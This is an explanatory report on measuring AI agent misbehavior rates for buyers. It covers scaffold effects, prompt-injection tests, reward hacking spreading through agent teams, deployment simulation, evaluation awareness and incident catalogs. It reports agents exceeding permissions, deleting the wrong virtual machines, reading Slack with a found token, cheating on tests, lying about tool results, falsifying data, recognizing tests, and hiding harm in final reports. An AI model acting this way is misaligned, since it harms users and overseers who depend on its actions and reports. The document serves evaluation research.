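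The size of this effect is uncertain. When the researchers varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time, the passage made a difference of only 2.6 points for GLM-4.6. When they repeated part of the smaller test with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the passage was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The finance department can reasonably expect written payment rules to help, but it can't predict how much from someone else's test.

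### The same model in different scaffolds

The main part of *Overeager Coding Agents* covered 500 scenarios and several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. The table shows how often two of the models overstepped with each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 12.8% |
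| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about twice as often as GLM-4.6 in Claude Code but less than half as often in Codex CLI, so the ranking reverses as it did in the invented table. Each figure comes from about 500 runs, so chance can't plausibly explain both differences.

The researchers attribute OpenHands' low rates to the way it asks before continuing. But a slightly later study by an overlapping team, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found high rates in OpenHands. *SNARE* ran five models in the same four scaffolds, with 500 harmless tasks for each of the 20 combinations. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. Every model had its highest or second-highest rate in OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped there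 in 42.8% of runs, compared with 1.1% in the earlier test.

The two tests counted different events. SNARE also flags a run if the agent added or deleted any file the task didn't call for, including changes a user would have accepted. An agent that leaves working files behind would do badly on SNARE but might do well on the earlier test. SNARE also adds pressure to its scenarios and gives each combination more of the kinds that most often make it overstep, so the combinations didn't all face the same mix. Qu and colleagues say their rates show how often they could provoke overstepping and are not base rates. A buyer can't tell from these two tests whether OpenHands is a cautious or reckless scaffold.

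For attacks, the best comparison is *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 128 cases pairs an ordinary request with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads. *HarnessRisk* tested four models in three general-purpose scaffolds, and two more models in one of them, with 384 runs per combination of model and scaffold. GLM-5.2 carried out the hidden instruction in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. Based on the logs, the scaffolds appear to differ in how they present a text's source and the authority behind it. For instance, GLM-5.2 released passwords in OpenClaw but refused the same request in Nanobot.

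The split used for the invented table also works on these published rates. For comparison, the last row is about how well agents solve coding tasks. It comes from *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), which used a more elaborate statistical model.

| Test | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager Coding Agents, 3 models in 4 scaffolds | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| SNARE, 5 models in 4 scaffolds | 17% | 57% | 26% |
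| SNARE without OpenHands | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| HarnessRisk, 4 models in 3 scaffolds | 66% | 19% | 16% |
| Coding ability, 10 models and 10 scaffolds | 81% | 14% | 5% |

SNARE's own analysis gives nearly the same split, with 21% of the variation attributed to the model, 56% to the scaffold and 23% to their interaction. But its conclusion that the scaffold matters most depends on including OpenHands. Among the other three scaffolds, the model explains half of the variation and the scaffold less than a tenth. There is no general answer to whether the model or the scaffold matters more, because including one unusual scaffold can change the result.

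The interaction between model and scaffold is more consistent, accounting for 16% to 41% of the variation in misbehavior, compared with 5% of the variation in coding ability. A small part of the interaction is sampling noise, but the gap suggests that buyers can trust a ranking of models by coding ability to hold across scaffolds more than a ranking by misbehavior.

The models with the lowest and highest rates tended to keep their ranks across scaffolds. GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate in all four of SNARE's scaffolds, and Kimi K2.6 had the highest of four models in all three of HarnessRisk's, though by only 0.2 points in Hermes. Other models' ranks changed a lot. GLM-5 had the second-lowest rate of five models in Claude Code and the highest in OpenHands.

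In both coding tests, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more often in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, than in OpenAI's or Google's, so buyers can't assume that a model behaves best in its developer's scaffold.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study with 60,112 scored answers, is the main evidence against a large scaffold effect. It tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals, with no scaffold and with three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point.

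These shares are not comparable with those in the table, which are shares of only the differences between combinations. Gringras's appear to be shares of all the variation between individual answers, most of which no scaffold could explain. Calculated the same way, SNARE's scaffold share would be about 6%, still well above 0.5%. The tasks also differ, because Gringras's models mostly answered multiple-choice questions, where the scaffold had no permissions to grant or files to protect.

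The third scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. It split each question among several copies of the model and usually dropped the answer options, so part of the decline came from a change in the question. The effect also varied by model. On the test of flattery, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that testers need to test each configuration, and the studies with larger scaffold effects recommend the same.

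### Other agents and the surrounding systems

Companies increasingly run agents in teams where each can read the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this affects cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

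When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that listed each member's code and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and gave the team agents no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

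Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. Of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat there. Warnings from honest agents worked better in another experiment. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

An accepted cheat in the record also affected some models more than others. Without one, GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 17%, a difference small enough to be chance. With one, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% and Terra in 58%. A buyer who had tested the two models alone would have had no reason to expect that gap. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other research in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more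 often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't settle how Anthropic's models behave in teams.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so 94% is not a forecast for other work. But cheating could spread the same way among agents that process invoices. Suppose A's agents share a log of past payments, and one of them splits an over-limit invoice into two payments that the system accepts and marks as paid. Other agents that read the log may do the same. A test of single agents with an empty log would miss this, and the incidents would come in clusters. The department should therefore put a few accepted violations in the test log, or keep the agents from reading one another's records.

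The systems around the agent also affect the rate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment, such as moving files with the answers out of the agent's reach, cut the rate of shortcuts by 88% without reducing task success. The equivalent for invoices would be a payment system that refuses payments to any account not on file. It would stop the agent's orders to wrong accounts before they reached the bank, whichever model the vendor used, so they wouldn't count as incidents.

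### Can a reference scaffold make rates comparable?

The usual response to this variation is to fix everything except the model, in particular by running every model in one reference scaffold. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues tested three developers' own coding products, then ran a larger set of models in one open-source scaffold. They warn against comparing the two sets of results. Even which problems counted as ambiguous differed slightly between them.

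Using different scaffolds for different models is often worse than using a common one. Bulut analyzed 166 public runs of a coding test and found that 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so nobody could tell how much of their success was due to the model. A common scaffold removes that problem. It also lets buyers see whether a developer's new model is better than its old one, which is hard if the scaffold changed too.

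Results for coding ability also carry over fairly well between scaffolds. Bulut estimated each model's ability without using the reference scaffold, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in that scaffold. But even task success can depend on the setup. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on a retail customer service test by up to 27 percentage points.

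*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects what the tester wants to know, so 1 is perfect and 0 is pure noise. The way a model fits its scaffold is part of what a buyer choosing between finished products wants to know, but it is a source of error for someone ranking models in general. Across 22 tests of task success, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models inside them.

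More tasks can't remove this error. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models rises only to

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / s),

where V is the variance due to each part and s is the number of scaffolds in the test. Hardy and colleagues found that even infinitely many tasks would add at most about 0.10, because each test covered so few scaffolds.

The ceiling for a single scaffold is roughly 0.7 in HarnessRisk and 0.2 in SNARE, estimated from the published misbehavior rates and adjusted for the small number of models and scaffolds. With three scaffolds, it would be about 0.9 and 0.4. A tracker would therefore give buyers a much better ranking by running every model in three quite different scaffolds than by using three times as many scenarios in one.

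Rates measured in a reference scaffold are less relevant to the department because the scaffold leaves out the vendors' own safeguards, such as A's supplier lookup. The department can't calculate how those safeguards would change the rates. Bulut tried to predict how well a model would do in a scaffold it had never run in, using separate results for the model and the scaffold. The predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, slightly worse than using the model's average in other scaffolds. An error of that size is tolerable for a success rate of about 50%, but far too large to distinguish 2 unauthorized payments per 10,000 from 5.

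A rate from a reference scaffold can therefore help the department make a shortlist, but to make the final choice it would need to test the finished products with its own payment rules in the prompt and the permissions it plans to grant. Testing two versions of the instructions, each with and without a shared log, gives four combinations. At the 85 risky invoices calculated earlier for each, that would take 340 per agent. The results would hold only until the vendor changed the deployment, and the model or scaffold can change even within one release.

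## Predicting the rate in real use before release

If vendor A puts a new model in its scaffold, the finance department will want to know the new rate of unauthorized payments before the agent handles real money. The vendor can estimate this rate by replaying recorded work with the new model, a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI tried it on ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with the real rates after release. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two, but a few were far off, and most of the evidence comes from chat.

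### Replaying recorded conversations

The method has five steps.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. OpenAI fixes the instructions of an automated judge for each category of misbehavior. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
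5. After release, OpenAI runs the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Vendor A could do the same with last month's 50,000 invoices. For each one, it would restore the inbox and supplier records as they stood when the invoice arrived, then let the new agent process it with a simulated bank. It would then count the unauthorized payments.

OpenAI simulated only one reply per conversation because, in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. An invoice agent takes several actions before it pays, so A would have to simulate the whole run.

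The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, eleven of which concern the content of replies, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished work it hadn't. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

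### Large changes and small ones

The simplest prediction is whether a behavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which covers only content categories and uses adversarial prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the usual test in 7.

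Three of the adversarial test's six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had scored zero on that part of the test, so the test predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the test seven. Neither method did much better than chance on the 14 smaller changes, of which the simulation got 8 right and the test 9.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

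| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the best evidence for the method. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Buyers would care about this behavior because an agent that invents the result of a supplier lookup could pay the wrong party.

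Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a rate counts the same whether it starts at 10 or 100. The correlation is high partly because behaviors that are common in one release tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rates. With either method, half the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate.

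The simulation failed this comparison, which Williams and colleagues had registered in advance as their main test. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the last release (p = 0.66, far above the usual 5% threshold). It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

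Before release, nobody knows which rates will change. A buyer who compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with GPT-5.2's actual rates would have seen eight rates predicted to change by at least a factor of 1.5. Five of them moved in the predicted direction. A large predicted change therefore justifies investigating a product, but not yet rejecting it.

### What went wrong

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Its rate tripled in GPT-5.4, although the simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear. The forecast was 21 times too low.

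To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since neither the model nor the users' requests had changed, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Inaccuracies in the simulation explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed one likely cause, a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves customers.

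This is encouraging for OpenAI, which can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the worst error involved a tool, and an invoice agent does nearly all its work through tools, so the finance department has less reason to be reassured.

The freezing step didn't go as planned either. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. The team didn't look at the real rates until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind, but they came after the release. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline, the previous release's rates or the adversarial prompts. The revised ones clearly beat the adversarial prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found errors in both baselines, and correcting them weakened that result to p = 0.047.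 They advise against treating the result as confirmation.

Rates also drifted within a release. For the typical category, the weekly rate moved more during the life of one model than it did between that model and the next. A new release made the bigger difference only for the categories that varied most. Some of the drift may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. The analysis leaves out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period.

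Drift makes any single figure less useful to a buyer. If A measured its rate of 2 per 10,000 in March and B measured its rate of 5 per 10,000 in June, when many suppliers change their bank details, part of the gap might reflect the season. The department should ask for rates from the same weeks, and a vendor that forecasts a rate should replay recent work. Williams and colleagues used a long period of past conversations and later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better.

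The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has had only one real success, in hindsight. It finds calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. Assuming the audit would catch any behavior that appeared at least 10 times in their 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out new behaviors more common than about 3 per 100,000 replies.

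OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method can measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A's rate of unauthorized payments, 2 per 10,000, is 40 times that, so a simulation of similar size could measure it. A transfer of $500,000 to a stranger might be too rare to measure.

### From chat to agents

The main study excludes most business buyers. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. It also leaves out any conversation with a file attached, and many invoices arrive as attachments.

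Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent needs working tools, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents, using only tasks for which they had a complete copy of the code.

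The simulating model had four aids. It could see what the tools had returned in the original run, execute commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past responses to similar requests, and read from network services without changing them. A judge model tested realism by comparing the original run with the simulated one and picking which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

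A simulated run can look real and still give the wrong rate, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and got roughly the same rates as in the original runs. This is the easiest case, because the same model tends to take the same path and the simulator can reuse the recorded responses. A new model may do something that no earlier agent tried. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behavior.

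The next release provided a partial check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severe unauthorized actions than GPT-5.5 when employees used it for coding. Monitoring of employees' actual use showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

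The same system card shows how the final step, checking the forecast, can fail. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, but then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates. Buyers can hold a vendor to its forecast only if the vendor keeps the old measuring procedure long enough to check it, and they could require this in the contract.

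OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the published figures closest to what the finance department wants, since they cover an agent with tools doing ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated judge flagged severe misbehavior, meaning actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs (6.3 per 10,000) and 73 of Sol's (13.5 per 10,000). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

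In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. Astra's runs had fewer flags overall than Sol's, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. A company that mainly worries about stolen credentials might therefore prefer Sol, despite its higher total.

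OpenAI warns against reading these figures as rates for customers, whose work differs from its employees' work. The comparison between the two models is more useful than either rate. OpenAI now compares simulations with each other wherever it can, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out.

The finance department would lose this advantage if each vendor ran its own simulation. Suppose the forecasts are 2 per 10,000 for A and 5 for B. If A's forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 and B's is too high by the same factor, the true rates are 3.2 and 3.1, so B is slightly safer. Errors of that size are close to typical for OpenAI's method. If the department replays the same invoices through both agents with one simulated bank, a flaw in the simulated bank will probably affect both forecasts in the same direction and leave their ranking unchanged.

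### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In both cases, the rate measured in testing may not match the rate in real use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave the complete record of a run to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the run came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored.

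| Source of the runs | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

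In each of the study's six groups of ordinary tests, the model identified 99% to 100% of runs as tests. It could usually tell from the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. It misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. On SWE-Bench, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it was in an alignment test, although the separate copy recognized every run as a test. Even so, a misbehavior rate from tests that look nothing like real work deserves suspicion. A more direct reason for suspicion is that the reasoning about grading and monitoring appeared in about three in four runs of the reward-hacking tests.

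Simulated chats avoided nearly all evaluation awareness, but simulated agent work has done less well with newer models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of the difference may be due to Astra itself rather than to flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain Astra's lower rate of severe flags, provided that any awareness shows up in the written reasoning.

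Apollo Research's tests of Astra, summarized in the same system card, were harder to interpret. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

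The finance department can make its own test harder to recognize by using old invoices with their original emails, rather than invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly $1,000 in an otherwise empty inbox. Before relying on the results, the department could mix records of test and real runs and ask a model to sort them. If the model can reliably tell them apart, the agent may also be able to recognize the test.

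### Forecasts without private data

Only a vendor has its customers' conversations, so all the forecasts above depend on OpenAI's account of its own data. Outsiders could instead replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

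Forecasts from WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behavior, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for conversations two or three years old, but a buyer who relied on these predictions would choose the model with the higher rate more than a third of the time.

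Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the judge couldn't read it, the average error for misbehavior such as lying about tools rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, an increase that could be due to chance.

The larger problem is that WildChat contains very little agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at the six behaviors they consider most relevant to agents, including false claims about tools and finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so the two numbers probably come from different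 calculations. The forecasts were clearly worse for agent-like behavior, but how much worse is uncertain.

Public conversations allow comparisons between developers, which private data rarely allows. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order.

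The agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious misbehavior, or that both methods mostly detect common faults, such as overconfidence or poor instruction-following. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is true. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

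A shared public test set for invoices would need realistic emails, supplier records and payment histories. Companies are unlikely to publish theirs, so an industry group might have to create the set and check with a few willing companies that it predicts their real incident rates.

### Extrapolating to rarer events

A simulation of 1 million conversations will probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance, much as the finance department weighted its four scenarios. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the AutoElicit researchers) extrapolates from near misses instead.

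The prediction starts from the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behavior. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, that request has an elicitation probability of 1%. A single attempt would probably show no misbehavior, but many attempts would reveal the risk. Two invoices that an agent has handled correctly so far can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to trigger misbehavior.

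The more queries a model receives, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query expected among n queries, then

−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n,

where c and d are constants. A plot of the left side against ln n is a straight line. The researchers estimate the line from the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to a much larger n. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

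In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the department tests 1,000 invoices and finds that the riskiest 1 in 100 has a 0.1% chance of an unauthorized payment, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The last two rows continue the pattern.

| Number of invoices | −ln p | Chance of an unauthorized payment on the riskiest invoice |
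|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

The department would also want to know the chance of at least one incident among all its invoices. Small risks add up across invoices, as they do across repeated attacks. If each of 50,000 invoices had a 1 in 50,000 chance of an unauthorized payment, the chance of at least one during the month would be 63%.

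Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the versions of both from before safety training, all now several generations old. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make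 a product look safer than it is.

An experiment closer to agent misbehavior used 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The researchers forecast how often a set of instructions would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer, using only samples in which none did. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve. However, answering a multiple-choice question is very different from taking an action such as making a payment.

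The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. Fraudsters who change their forgeries when one fails would break that assumption. Because the line depends on only ten points, another sample of invoices could give a noticeably different forecast.

Cost is another obstacle for agents. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular reply directly from the model, without generating it many times. The chance of an unauthorized payment depends on a series of actions, so the department would have to run each invoice many times to estimate it. At $1.12 per run, the cost in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, running 1,000 invoices 100 times each would cost $112,000. Even then, most invoices with a 0.1% chance would show no unauthorized payments. The department could save money by stopping early on invoices that look safe, since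 only the riskiest ones affect the forecast.

The forecast may be off by a factor of ten, so the department can't tell from it whether to expect a $500,000 mistake once a year or once a decade. But the repeated runs show which invoices the agent is most likely to get wrong, and the department could require a clerk to approve similar invoices before the agent pays them.

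## Counting incidents after deployment

Once an agent is paying real invoices, the finance department can count its unauthorized payments instead of forecasting them. To calculate a rate, the department also needs to know how many invoices the agent handled. It can easily look this up for its own agent, but getting the number for anyone else's is nearly impossible. Public catalogs of agent incidents now hold thousands of entries but don't record how much work the agents did.

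### Four catalogs without a denominator

Two catalogs, *The Agent Incident Registry* and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (also called ROGUE-AI), collect public reports of agent failures and attacks. METR lists cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The largest collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, gathers unverified user complaints from public posts.

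| Catalog | Entries | What an entry is | Entries with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 487 | A disclosed event involving an agent, including attacks that researchers only demonstrated | 184 |
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 199 | An agent's action that caused harm or served an attacker, including in tests and demonstrations | 72 |
| METR | 44 | A deliberate act against the user's intention | Not recorded |
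| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 | A user's report of misbehavior | 739 rated significant or severe |

The share of registry entries with real harm is a poor measure of danger because it depends almost entirely on how each event became public. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records that describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 that come from researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness. If researchers published another hundred harmless demonstrations, the overall share would fall from 38% to 31%, even though agents in real use would be no less dangerous.

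The same problem can make autonomy misleadingly appear to cause harm. Among records in which a generative agent acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are researchers' findings. Among attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, the share of cases involving harm is about the same, at 6 of 7 for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but the registry's data can't establish that.

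*Replication of Agentic Security Events* reports rates because it rebuilt many of the incidents offline and ran current models through them. Five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs that contained the hazard blamed for the original incident, such as a test database shared with a live website. Without the hazard, the models caused harm in at most 1% of runs. To estimate its own incident rate from these figures, a company would have to know how often its agents meet such hazards.

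The project also shows how unreliable the raw reports are. Of the 253 incidents it collected, it corrected 76 and found that 2 contradicted their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

User complaints have a different bias, toward the kinds of people who post them. Reward Hacking in the Wild uses an AI classifier to label its published reports, which come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers gather. Errors in other kinds of work are less likely to appear there. For example, a clerk whose agent paid the wrong supplier would more likely call the bank than post on these sites.

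### How a catalog can reverse a ranking

The number of public reports about a vendor is a product of four things:

public reports = exposure × incident rate × share noticed × share disclosed.

A buyer wants to know the second factor, but the other three can easily obscure it. Suppose A's agent pays 100 million invoices a year across all its customers, while B's pays 10 million. A sends its customers clear records, so they notice half of the unauthorized payments, while B's customers notice a fifth. A is also more open, so 1% of the unauthorized payments its customers notice become public, compared with 0.5% for B.

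| | Vendor A | Vendor B | A's figure divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Unauthorized payments a year | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Noticed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Public | 100 | 5 | 20 |

B's agent causes two and a half times as many incidents per invoice as A's, but A has twenty times as many public incidents. Even if the buyer knew how many invoices each agent paid, A would have 1 public incident per million invoices and B would have 0.5, so A would still look twice as dangerous. The buyer also needs to know what share of incidents each vendor's customers notice and what share become public.

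All three distortions probably affect the real catalogs. Coding agents account for 67 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, more than any other kind of agent, and they are also among the most widely used. Disclosure habits affect the counts at least as much as usage does. METR took 24 of its 44 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is higher at least partly because its system cards describe individual incidents. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

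Detection can also differ between models. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). If the two caused equal harm in real use, Luna's users would probably notice more of it and post more complaints.

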